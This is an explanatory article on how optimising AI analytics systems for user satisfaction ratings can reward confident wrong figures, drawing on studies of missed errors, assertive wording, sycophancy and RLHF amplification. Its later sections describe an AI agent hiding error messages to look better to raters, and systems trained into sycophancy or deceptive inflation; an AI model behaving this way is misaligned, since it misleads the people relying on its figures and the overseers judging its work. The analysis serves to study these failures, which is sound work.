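# Goodhart's law in AI analytics: what goes wrong when user satisfaction ratings guide changes to the system

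## What is an AI analytics system, and how do user ratings come to change it?

An AI analytics system turns a plain-language question about a company's data into database queries and reports the result. A marketing manager can type a question into a chat window and get a figure within minutes, instead of waiting for an analyst. Two AI companies published detailed accounts of their own systems in 2026. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system that works on a data platform with more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets. In *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude*, Anthropic (2026) claims that its model Claude handles 95% of the company's business analytics queries and is about 95% accurate by the company's own measure.

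Users can often give an answer a satisfaction rating, which records their immediate reaction as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a helpfulness score, for example. Ratings are easy to collect, whereas checking an answer takes an analyst's time, so companies may be tempted to use ratings to decide how to change the system. The risk is described by Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing one cares about, tends to stop tracking that thing once people or machines optimise it. A company that keeps whatever its staff rate highly could end up with a system that pleases them more but misinforms them more often. As of October 2026, no company appears to have published a case of this happening to an analytics system. The evidence comes from chat assistants, coding tools and laboratory experiments, and only partly applies to analytics.

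### One question, from wording to thumbs-up

Suppose that on Wednesday 7 October 2026 someone at a software company asks: "how many active users did we have last week?"

The wording leaves several things open. Using nearly the same example, Anthropic asks which actions make a user "active", whether the count includes fraudulent accounts, and how far back it should look. "Last week" could mean Monday 28 September to Sunday 4 October, or the seven days that ended yesterday. Anthropic's written instructions tell its system to use the last complete calendar week. A system can give a qualified answer, which says what is uncertain or ambiguous or asks for a definition. It can also give a confident guess, which is a single unqualified figure based on weak grounds. OpenAI's system does something in between. It asks for clarification and, if the user does not reply, uses a default such as the last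 seven or 30 days.

The next choice is which table to use. Xu and colleagues quote an OpenAI employee who complained of many similar tables, some of which include logged-out users while others do not. In an invented example, the product had 100,000 distinct visitors in the calendar week. Of these, 30,000 never logged in, and 5,000 of the remaining accounts were fraudulent. The answer is then 100,000, 70,000 or 65,000, depending on the table and the filter.

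Many companies try to settle such matters in advance with a semantic layer, a machine-readable collection of their agreed metric definitions. If "weekly active users" has an entry there, the system uses that definition and gets the same number as every company dashboard. Anthropic requires its system to try the semantic layer first and write its own query only if the layer has no suitable metric. People are responsible for the definitions. When Anthropic had a language model generate them from raw tables and old queries, the results looked plausible but reproduced the ambiguities the layer was meant to remove and lowered the system's test scores.

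A database query is an instruction that tells the database which records to select and what to compute from them, usually in a language called SQL. For our question it might read:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT account_id)
FROM logins
WHERE login_date BETWEEN '2026-09-28' AND '2026-10-04'
  AND is_fraud = FALSE
```

Without the last line, the query returns 70,000 instead of 65,000. Both versions run without an error message. Xu and colleagues list similar mistakes, such as joins that match many records in one table to many in another, and unhandled missing values, and warn that these can silently invalidate a result.

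The system then returns a figure in the chat, say 70,000, that includes fraud, although the company's agreed definition excludes it. The user doesn't know about the fraud filter, thinks the number looks about right, clicks thumbs-up and pastes it into a slide. This is a silent error, a wrong answer that looks plausible and is used without objection.

The thumbs-up recorded satisfaction, which differs from both correctness and usefulness. An answer is correct if it matches the company's definition and the data, and useful if it helps someone decide or understand something. The reply "65,000" would have been correct but of little use to a manager who wanted to know why the number had dropped. Anthropic's data team found that a system that knew only which tables to query gave correct numbers but stopped short of insight. A clarifying question such as "do you want to count logged-out visitors?"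 may be the most useful reply available and still irritate a person in a hurry. Putting the word "correct" on the button does not solve this, because most users can judge only whether an answer appears accurate. The data-platform company Databricks places the question "Is this correct?" under each answer from its analytics product, Genie, but its manual, *Test and monitor a Genie Agent*, describes "Yes" as confirming that the response appears accurate.

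### What Anthropic's Slack agent records

The post *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, August 2026) describes how Anthropic brought its analytics system into the workplace chat program Slack, where anyone in a channel can ask it questions. The company logs a structured record of every question. The record shows which versions of which skill files (text files with instructions for working with the data) the agent loaded, whether the user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or replied with a correction, and whether the tables involved had open data-quality warnings.

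The log feeds two dashboard views. One tracks adoption, meaning the share of queries that use the company's governed definitions rather than improvised SQL. The other tracks correctness, measured in each subject area by the rate of thumbs-down reactions and corrections. Peng and Zhao call this rate the "online proxy for accuracy between eval runs". "Proxy" is accurate, because the rate can fall when the agent makes fewer mistakes or when fewer people object to its mistakes, and the log alone doesn't show which has happened.

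Anthropic supplements the rate with verified evaluations, which are tests that compare answers with results established independently of users' opinions. The company ties each test question to a fixed date so that the correct answer does not change. It initially required a score of around 90% in a subject area before announcing the system to staff there. Each week, it reviews the test results alongside the share of responses that drew a correction. OpenAI similarly tests its system against golden queries, which are database queries written or approved by an expert, and uses their results as reference answers.

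Neither of Anthropic's posts reports a Goodhart failure. The company saw its test accuracy drift from about 95% to about 65% within a month, but it attributes the fall to documents that had gone out of date as the data model changed. Peng and Zhao found adoption the most helpful metric, rather than thumbs ratings, because a dip in adoption nearly always pointed to an outdated skill file or a new kind of question. The case is relevant because the log links each user reaction to the version of the instructions behind the answer. With that record, a team could easily find the version users liked best and keep it, though Peng and Zhao do not say that anyone does this.

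### Four routes from a rating to a change

User ratings change an AI analytics system only when people or software act on them. Staff can edit prompts and documents after reading a dashboard, or use experiments to choose which version to launch. Software can search for better-rated prompts, and developers can train a model on the ratings. These routes differ mainly in optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection among many variants pushes a system towards higher scores.

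Editing by staff exerts the least pressure. Managers of Databricks' Genie see a weekly digest of thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, read the flagged conversations and adjust the instructions or example queries. Databricks states that user feedback alone does not change the system's behaviour, and an employee who posts on the company's forum as Lu_Wang_ENB_DBX also distinguishes curating the system's materials from automatically tuning a model. Anthropic has automated part of the work with a program that scans Slack channels every few hours for phrases typical of corrections, drafts a one-line fix to the relevant document and sends it to the person responsible for that subject. In both cases a human can look at the query, decide that the user was mistaken and change nothing. Ratings still influence which answers staff review, though, because a wrong answer with a thumbs-up gives nobody a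 reason to check it.

OpenAI's system loosens this check somewhat. After a user corrects it, the system offers to save the correction as a memory, either for that user or for everyone. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the system could not filter for a particular experiment until a memory supplied the exact text to match. They mention no expert review of what users save, so a mistaken correction could presumably spread as easily as a sound one.

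An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of a system and compares the outcomes. A company might show half its staff a version that lists its assumptions before the figure, and the other half a version that gives only the figure, then launch whichever earns more thumbs-up. A single test optimizes only weakly for ratings because it chooses between just two versions. But the company now decides by rating, without anyone having to read an answer, and small preferences accumulate over many launches. In practice, the number of users limits testing of an in-house analytics system. Distinguishing a thumbs-up rate of 82% from one of 80% at the usual statistical thresholds takes about 6,000 rated answers for each version. A consumer chat product collects that many quickly, while a company with a few hundred occasional users may wait months.

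Software can search for better prompts by trying many candidates. *REprompt* (2026) sorts current methods into two groups: some search through possible prompts, while others start from the feedback available in practice, and one of these uses human preferences alone. Commercial tools already accept ratings as input. ZeroEval takes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on live answers, along with any reasons and expected outputs that users supply. It then proposes new prompt versions and validates them before the customer rolls one out. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* uses Good/Bad annotations, written critiques and automatic grades, and can start with as few as three examples. These tools aren't limited to chat, so a company could already use one to revise the prompt of its analytics system.

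In *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025), a paper on processing public comments, a language model writes new prompts on demand, and an algorithm uses occasional human feedback to divide its trials between prompts that have done well and prompts it has hardly tried. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) studies a case closer to a dashboard, where the software receives one overall score for each prompt variant and no information about individual answers. Its experiments allowed 30 evaluations per task. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve and the software keeps the highest, the best of 30 lies on average about 2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 0.6 for the better of two. That lead comes partly from real quality and partly from luck.

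Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, give an example of how much such a lead can shrink. They ran a prompt optimiser on five benchmarks, covering law, knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. The average gain was 7.9 percentage points on the validation questions and 5.2 on questions held back for a final test. The average also hid changes on individual questions. In one case, the outcomes of up to 17 questions flipped, but the net change was a single question. The benchmarks scored correct answers and did not involve company databases, so the result is not direct evidence about user ratings. It does show that the gains measured during a search can be overstated even when the score measures the right thing.

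Of the ways ratings can change a system, training the model on them optimizes most strongly for high ratings. In this kind of training, developers collect people's judgements of answers and adjust the model's internal parameters to make the kinds of answers people preferred more likely. The training procedure uses the judgements to assign each output a number, called a reward, and adjusts the model to increase it. Because this requires far more scored answers than people can provide, developers often train a second model to predict the ratings. Training makes many tiny changes to the parameters, and no one can read them as they would an edited prompt. It strengthens whatever tended to earn good ratings, which may include sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

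Anthropic, OpenAI and Databricks describe changing their analytics systems through staff edits and saved corrections. None of the three mentions using thumbs-up rates to decide which versions to launch, or training a model on users' ratings of its answers to data questions. This is only limited reassurance, because the general-purpose models underlying such systems have usually been trained on human feedback before they are given access to a company's tables.

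### Where Goodhart's law comes from

*Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on an unsigned blog and apparently written by the British economist Charles Goodhart himself, traces the law to monetary policy. It says that in the early 1970s central banks wanted a quantity they could steer to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart concluded that a regularity found in past figures "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The account describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

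The Reserve Bank of Australia hosted the July 1975 conference in Sydney where Goodhart spoke, and it lists his paper on British monetary management as the first to mention the law. The familiar short version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities. She was following Hoskin, who had put it almost identically in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996).

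In an analytics system, the regularity is that answers with a thumbs-up are right more often than answers with a thumbs-down. That may well hold while nobody acts on the ratings. Strathern's wording is too sweeping if taken literally, because a measure can remain informative long after it becomes a target. How quickly it decays depends on the pressure and on how closely it followed the goal to begin with. The first-person account adds that authorities that have set a target often want to show they have met it, and may change their own behaviour or overlook other people's manipulation to claim success. A data team that reports its thumbs-down rate to management has the same incentive.

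## What does a good rating say about an answer?

A satisfaction rating can track correctness only as far as users notice mistakes. A thumbs-down from a user who spotted a wrong figure carries information about accuracy, but a user who misses the mistake reacts to the wrong answer as they would to a right one. The available evidence comes from experiments on AI data analysis, general chat and economic decisions, none of which compared the thumbs ratings of a working analytics system with checked results.

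### Why a wrong figure looks like a right one

Anthropic explains the difficulty by comparing data work with coding. A programming task usually has many acceptable solutions, and documentation and automated tests catch many of the bad ones. A data question often has a single correct answer from a single correct source, with "no deterministic way of proving the correctness". If a programmer's code counts some accounts twice, a test may fail, but a manager who is told there are 70,000 active users instead of 65,000 would find either number plausible.

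*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which 21 programmers spent an average of 22.4% of their session thinking about and verifying suggestions from the coding assistant Copilot. Someone who uses a chat window to get a number because they don't want to wait for an analyst is unlikely to spend as much of their time checking it.

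Most users could not check the figure even if they wanted to. Analysts and documentation used to steer people towards carefully curated datasets. Anthropic warns that a chat-based system separates users from that expertise, and that a company cannot rely on them to validate results because they don't know the data. Peng and Zhao add that Slack removes the context a dashboard would provide. A sudden jump stands out against the trend line on a dashboard, but a Slack reply may contain only one or two numbers, and people who don't regularly look at those numbers are likely to accept them. Peng and Zhao also write that the system can give a wrong answer with full confidence because it has read an outdated copy of its instructions.

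Anthropic has a few partial defences against silent errors. Each answer has a footer showing its type of source, how fresh the data is and who is responsible for it. A human must approve anything that goes to the company's leadership, and an automatic daily test compares the most important metrics with approved dashboards. The company admits it has no robust solution yet. The footer, for example, helps only if the user reads "raw table, freshness unknown" and understands it as a warning.

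### How often people catch the mistakes

Anthropic's posts describe the company's own experience and don't measure how many errors its users miss. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) comes closer to measuring this, in a study of marketing and sales professionals, who are much like the intended users of an analytics system. The researchers showed them AI-generated analyses of marketing data with plain-language explanations of the code, repeatedly told them that the AI often made mistakes, and asked them to find some. The participants still frequently missed flaws serious enough to compromise a decision, and many of these flaws required no technical knowledge to recognise. Users at work get no such warning before each answer, so they would presumably catch even fewer flaws.

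Knowing SQL doesn't solve the problem. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), 20 people who could write SQL answered data questions, either by writing queries themselves in Snowflake, a database product, or by using SQL-LLM, in which a language model writes the query. They finished each query 31% faster with SQL-LLM but got only 46% right, compared with 64% by hand. The gap could be due to chance in such a small sample (p = 0.08), and it shrinks from 18 to 14 percentage points if one session in which the system timed out is excluded.

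In the same study, the researchers recorded and coded what 11 of the participants said while working. Expressions of satisfaction were a poor guide to whether the final answer was right, with or without the language model. The sample is small, and making a satisfied remark is not quite the same as clicking a rating. But these participants could read the queries, and the task hints named the columns they needed. Most users of an analytics system have neither advantage.

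Neat presentation can lead people to trust an answer without checking it. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied novices who made charts with ChatGPT. Eight participants said they trusted the charts because they looked clear, even when the charts had design flaws they had not recognised. One of them reported high trust and satisfaction although the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. The researchers identified only three attempts to verify data in the entire study. Design flaws are a different problem from wrong numbers, but they are at least visible on the screen, unlike a missing fraud filter.

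Users may be especially bad at catching errors they already share. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* summarises earlier research in which participants gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when the estimates matched their own initial errors. Suppose a colleague has always given a manager the unfiltered count of active users, so the manager expects about 70,000. The correct figure of 65,000 would look suspicious, and the manager would be more likely to give a thumbs-up to the wrong answer of 70,000.

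### Assertive wording, length and refusals

If users can't tell whether a figure is right, other features of the answer can influence their rating more. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this for general chatbot answers. The language models it used are long obsolete, but the experiment is about human judgement, which has presumably changed less.

They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, a second group marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the answer was. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with factual errors were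 as follows:

| Style of answer | Errors reported by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in the opposite order from the researchers. They reported about one error for every eleven the researchers found in assertive answers, but more than one for every two in cautious answers.

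Not all of this carries over to analytics. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, while an answer about active users contains one main figure whether it is hedged or not. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' leniency towards assertive answers is more worrying, and could be greater in analytics. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but a manager can't use either to find out whether a company's user count should exclude fraud.

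Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. This doesn't prove that assertiveness caused the higher scores, because better answers may also sound more assertive. In a separate analysis of 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered it, but much less. The researchers note that anyone can spot a refusal, whereas checking facts takes effort. Consistent with this, crowdworkers agreed more on refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on factual errors (0.64).

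An analytics system should sometimes decline to answer. Peng and Zhao built theirs to tell users when a question needs data outside the governed tables, and instructed it to refuse a forecast when the data series is too short or too noisy. Users who react like the crowdworkers would mark such replies down. They might also mark down a qualified answer that asks for a definition before giving a number.

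However, the experiment is weaker evidence against qualified answers in general. Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to respond defensively, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and 24% of the resulting answers were refusals, compared with 3.5% normally. An answer such as "65,000, or 70,000 if you include fraudulent accounts" is qualified but sounds competent. They did not test answers like this, so we can't tell from their results whether users would mark them down.

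Crowdworkers preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. A few sentences of explanation around the figure of 70,000 might therefore improve the answer's rating without making the figure more correct. However, the study did not vary length separately from content, and some of the longer answers may have been better. Style can even be a useful clue to accuracy. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of answers written in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language, but the crowdworkers' error reports barely reflected this difference.

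Similar problems arise in coding, even though answers there are easier to test. Hosking and colleagues cite a study in which Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human ones. People preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's team attributed the preference to the answers' verbose and chatty style, which Hosking and colleagues link to their own findings.

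### Do users reward a system for agreeing with them?

An answer can also please by confirming what the user already believes, and there is some evidence that this works. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, cite research by Sun and Wang on attitudes to autonomous vehicles, in which a chatbot that agreed with people without flattering them gained their trust. Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, which covers far more kinds of decision, gives reason to doubt that users always want more agreement.

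Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026. Each participant completed ten of 30 decision tasks, which ranged from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger. After reading a task, participants stated which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, assigned at random. The only difference between them was an added instruction telling the more sycophantic chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

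The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%. After each chat, participants rated its usefulness and their enjoyment on five-point scales, and chose whether they wanted the same chatbot for a future task. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. The share who wanted it again was 1.5 percentage points lower, which was only marginally significant. All three differences are small; for comparison, GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher than GPT-4o for usefulness. But if people reliably rewarded extra agreement, the more sycophantic chatbot should have scored higher.

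Chatting with the ordinary chatbot also improved decisions. On the seven tasks with an objectively correct answer, it reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. Across all 30 tasks, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect in either direction. The economists' explanation is that even a flattering chatbot can offer useful information and raise points people had neglected.

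The researchers also considered whether the commercial market might produce worse behaviour than their experiment. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but sycophancy had shown no significant upward trend since 2024. Participants tended to ask for the chatbot on tasks where they later found it more useful, not on those where it reinforced their leanings most. They also asked for it more often when a task had an objectively correct answer. This suggests that people value accuracy when they look for help, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from their ratings.

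A company could reasonably conclude that its analytics system would not get better ratings by praising every hunch. But the experiment did not include a system that agrees less than today's chatbots do, so it leaves open whether users would prefer one. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that their results don't show that people dislike sycophancy as such. AI companies may already have adjusted their models to the level of sycophancy that users like best.

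The experiment is even weaker evidence about confident wrong figures. It varied how much the chatbot supported a person's leaning, while the false figure of 70,000 contains no flattery and may reach someone with no prior opinion. The participants also had much better means of judging the advice. They had to answer two comprehension questions before each task, and in the tax task, for instance, they could read the tax schedules themselves, whereas a manager who receives a number in Slack has no equivalent source to check.

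In the analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors on the objective tasks by 0.12 standard deviations and raised participants' certainty by 0.14. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by 0.04 and raised certainty by 0.17. The differences between the two chatbots could be due to chance (p = 0.09 for errors and p = 0.54 for certainty), so Conlon and Schwardmann have not shown that extra sycophancy makes people both surer and less accurate. On the other 23 tasks, extra sycophancy did make participants significantly surer. Yet participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful overall, which suggests that their ratings reflected more than how certain they felt.

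### Who rates, and why they click thumbs-down

Participants in that experiment rated every chat because the researchers asked them to. Rating an analytics system is usually voluntary, and dissatisfied users may leave without giving a rating. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much dissatisfaction stays hidden in general chat. The study asked 1,058 people to complete everyday tasks with one of 20 language models and to note privately what they thought of the replies. Their notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, while their messages to the chatbot in the same conversations contained 450.

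The researchers did not study thumbs ratings, and clicking a button takes less effort than writing a complaint. They also caution that asking people to record their thoughts can sharpen their reactions. Still, many users evidently keep their objections to themselves. They may have another reason to do so in a shared Slack channel, where colleagues can see a thumbs-down and an employee may hesitate to dispute a number the boss has just welcomed.

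An invented example shows the combined effect of unrated answers and missed errors. Suppose an analytics system answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Users notice 20 of the 100 wrong answers and click thumbs-down on 10 of them. They notice no error in the other 980 answers, 80 of which are wrong. They click thumbs-up on 5% of these 980 and thumbs-down on 1%, with the thumbs-down perhaps given because the reply was slow.

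| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45 | 9 | 846 |
| Wrong answers, error noticed | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answers, error missed | 4 | 1 | 75 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 8% | 55% | 9% |

A thumbs-down is worth investigating here, because more than half of the answers that received one are wrong. A thumbs-up means very little, since answers with a thumbs-up are wrong almost as often as answers with no rating. Of the 100 errors, 85 are in unrated answers. The result depends heavily on how many errors users notice. If they noticed 80 of the 100 instead of 20, only about 2% of the answers with a thumbs-up would be wrong.

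The nine thumbs-down clicks on correct answers could have several causes. One is slowness, which can be a side effect of greater accuracy. Anthropic added a review step in which its model Claude aggressively challenges the assumptions behind a draft answer. The step raised accuracy on the company's tests by 6% but made replies take 72% longer. An impatient user might give the more accurate version a lower rating. Another is unwelcome news. A marketing manager who learns that sign-ups fell during an expensive campaign may click thumbs-down out of annoyance, or because the figure seems too low to be true. A thumbs-down looks the same in these cases as it does when the figure is wrong. How often these cases occur in analytics systems is unknown.

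In general chat, many complaints concern things other than accuracy. Jin and colleagues used a language model to sort people's private reactions, and it classified 72% as affirmation and 3% as partial satisfaction. Complaints about the relevance of the content made up 12%, and complaints about presentation and scope made up about 6% each. No category was specifically for factual errors, although some of the complaints about content may have involved them.

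Written corrections are more informative than clicks. Anthropic looks for phrases such as "that's the wrong table" and "you're missing the fraud filter", which help the data team find the error. But only someone who knows about the fraud filter can write the second one, so it is risky to compare departments by their complaint rates. If the finance staff know their tables well and the marketing staff don't, finance could complain more even though its answers are more accurate, because the marketing staff might not recognize the errors in theirs.

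### What ratings measure well

Ratings are much better evidence about things that users can see. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request, the crowdworkers scored it below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. Users of an analytics system can likewise easily notice that they asked about customers and got a reply about orders. They also know best what they meant by "last week". If the system counted the past seven days and the user wanted the calendar week, a thumbs-down is accurate evidence of a misunderstanding, even if the query ran perfectly.

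Usefulness is also partly for the user to judge. According to Peng and Zhao, most people who want data ask open-ended questions, such as what is causing a dip, and a data team that checked only the numbers would not notice if the replies didn't help. Ratings are worth collecting because they can reveal this problem, as well as unreadable charts, slow replies, and repeated refusals to answer questions that people need answered.

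Asking users to rate accuracy separately from overall satisfaction may not produce two independent measurements. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to the wrong request, they also marked it as less factual, even though an irrelevant statement can be true. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first, which then influences how they judge specific errors. A user who likes an answer may therefore click "correct" for much the same reasons as "helpful".

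How much a rating tells us about accuracy also depends on who gives it. A finance analyst who has just calculated the figure by hand can tell that 70,000 is wrong, so their thumbs-down is close to an expert check. A new employee who clicks thumbs-up on 70,000 may only mean that the answer was quick and easy to understand. To find out how often a thumbs-up like this goes to a correct figure, a data team has to check a sample of the answers itself, including some that nobody rated.

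## Why can raising the rating produce more wrong answers?

Suppose a company has two versions of its analytics system and keeps the one that users rate higher. Both versions answer easy questions correctly. On hard questions, such as those about a metric the company has no agreed definition for, version A gives a qualified answer, while version B gives a confident guess.

In this invented example, users ask each version 100 questions, 70 easy and 30 hard. Approval is the share of answers that would get a thumbs-up if every user rated every answer. Users approve of 80% of the answers they accept as correct, 40% of qualified answers, and 10% of answers in which they notice an error. On the hard questions, version B guesses right 10 times and wrong 20 times, and users notice 5 of the errors.

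| | Version A: approvals | Version B: approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 70 easy questions, correct answers | 56 | 56 |
| 30 hard questions, qualified answers | 12 | – |
| 10 hard questions, correct guesses | – | 8 |
| 15 hard questions, wrong guesses, error missed | – | 12 |
| 5 hard questions, wrong guesses, error noticed | – | 0.5 |
| **Total approvals** | **68** | **76.5** |
| **Wrong answers** | **0** | **20** |

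The company keeps version B because its approval is 8.5 points higher, and wrong answers rise from 0 to 20. A larger A/B test would not prevent this, because users really do approve of version B more often. More data would only make the company surer of its choice.

Version B gives more correct figures than version A, 80 compared with 70. But even if qualified answers were worth nothing, version B would be better overall only if a wrong figure did less than half as much harm as a correct figure does good. A wrong figure in a budget could easily do more harm than that.

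### When guessing earns the higher rating

The example follows from a general condition. Let u be the approval of answers that users accept, h the approval of qualified answers, and v the approval of answers that users can see are wrong. Let q be the chance that a guess is right, and d the share of wrong guesses that users notice. The average approval of a guess is then:

```
q·u + (1 − q)·[(1 − d)·u + d·v]  =  u − (1 − q)·d·(u − v)
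```

A guess earns more approval than a qualified answer when this exceeds h, which means:

```
d < (u − h) / ((1 − q)·(u − v))
```

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.40 / (0.667 × 0.70), or about 86%. Users noticed only 25% of the wrong guesses, so guessing led to higher ratings. Such a low share is plausible because the crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues also missed most of the errors in assertive chatbot answers.

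Guessing can earn a higher rating than giving qualified answers even if every guess is wrong. With q = 0, the threshold falls to 57%, so users would still have to notice more than half the errors before qualified answers earned the higher rating. If more than 43% of guesses are right, guessing earns the higher rating even if users notice every mistake, because qualified answers annoy them more overall than the errors do. The formula doesn't include any harm the errors do later.

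The 40% approval rate for qualified answers is the least certain number. If users approved of more than 68% of them and the other numbers stayed the same, version A would get the higher rating. The experiment by Hosking and colleagues does not show whether well-worded qualified answers would reach that level. The formula also holds only if users like a wrong answer as much as a right one until they notice the error.

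Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, find a similar threshold in a mathematical model of training on human feedback. The paper starts with ChatGPT users, who give thumbs ratings without seeing the web pages behind an answer. In its simplest example, an AI agent is supposed to install two pieces of software, and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second installation, the person can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the person thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In simulations, the agent switched to honest logging at exactly the threshold the theory predicted.

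Lang and colleagues prove more generally that when the best behaviour differs from the behaviour that looks best to raters, a system trained to look best must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it looks better by increasing how much raters overestimate its work, as version B does with its unnoticed errors. In overjustification, it does too much to prove its worth. An analytics system might attach pages of checks to every figure because users underrate short correct answers.

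The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the raters see, and the examples use simulated people. In the model, however, raters who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly would give feedback that leads to the right behaviour. If the users of version B knew that two thirds of its answers to hard questions were wrong, they would presumably approve of fewer than 80% of those that look fine.

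### How optimisation multiplies the guesses

An A/B test makes a single choice between two versions. Training on ratings instead changes how often one system guesses, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate by how much. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on people's judgements. Their subject is sycophancy, but the theorem holds for any property of an answer that one can score, including whether it is a confident guess. For a single question, it says:

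```
share of guesses after training − share before  =  Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z
```

The symbols have the following meanings:

- g is 1 if an answer is a confident guess and 0 if it is a qualified answer.
- r is the answer's reward, here its predicted approval on a scale from 0 to 1.
- β is the optimisation pressure. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original system, and a larger β makes the penalty smaller.
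- e^(βr) is the weight by which training multiplies an answer's original probability. At β = 5, ten extra percentage points of approval make the weight about 1.65 times as large.
- Z is the average weight. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
- Cov is the covariance between g and the weight, calculated over the answers the system gave before training. It is positive if guesses have a higher average weight than qualified answers.

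So training increases guessing exactly when guesses carry more weight than qualified answers. For a yes-or-no property like this one, Shapira and colleagues rewrite the formula as:

```
change in the share of guesses  =  p·(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀) / Z
```

Here p is the share of guesses before training, m₁ the average weight of a guess, and m₀ the average weight of a qualified answer.

Suppose the system guesses in 30% of its attempts to answer one hard question from the invented example. By the earlier formula, a guess has an average approval of 0.683, compared with 0.40 for a qualified answer. For simplicity, assume that every answer's reward equals the average approval for its type. At β = 5, m₁ is 30.5, m₀ is 7.4 and Z is 14.3. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (30.5 − 7.4) / 14.3, or 0.34, so the share of guesses rises from 30% to 64%. At β = 10, it reaches 88%. If two thirds of the guesses are still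 wrong, the chance of a wrong figure rises from 20% to 43% at β = 5 and 59% at β = 10.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the effect depends on how often the system guesses at the start. A system that starts by guessing 1% of the time would reach 4% at β = 5 and 15% at β = 10. A system that never guesses would not start, because optimisation in this model can amplify a behaviour but not create it.

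Ratings can have the same effect without any training. In best-of-N selection, the system drafts N answers to a question, a scoring model based on past ratings scores them, and the user sees only the winner. The corresponding theorem is:

```
share of guesses among winners − share among drafts  =  N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))
```

U is the proportion of the system's possible drafts that score no higher than a given draft. A draft in the middle of the ranking has U = 0.5. With N = 8, its weight is 0.5 to the power of 7, or about 0.008, while a draft at the top has a weight of 1. Larger values of N therefore favour whatever is common among the highest-scoring drafts.

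Suppose an analytics system writes several drafts and shows the user the one with the highest score. If 30% of drafts are guesses and every guess outscores every qualified answer, the user sees a guess whenever at least one draft is a guess. That happens 51% of the time with two drafts, 76% with four and 94% with eight. A company could add this selection step in an afternoon and regard it as a quality filter.

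### Where the tilt comes from, and how common it is

Shapira and colleagues theorize that the bias comes from the people who judge the answers. They analyse reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences from comparisons of two answers. For sycophancy, the decisive comparisons are between an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it.

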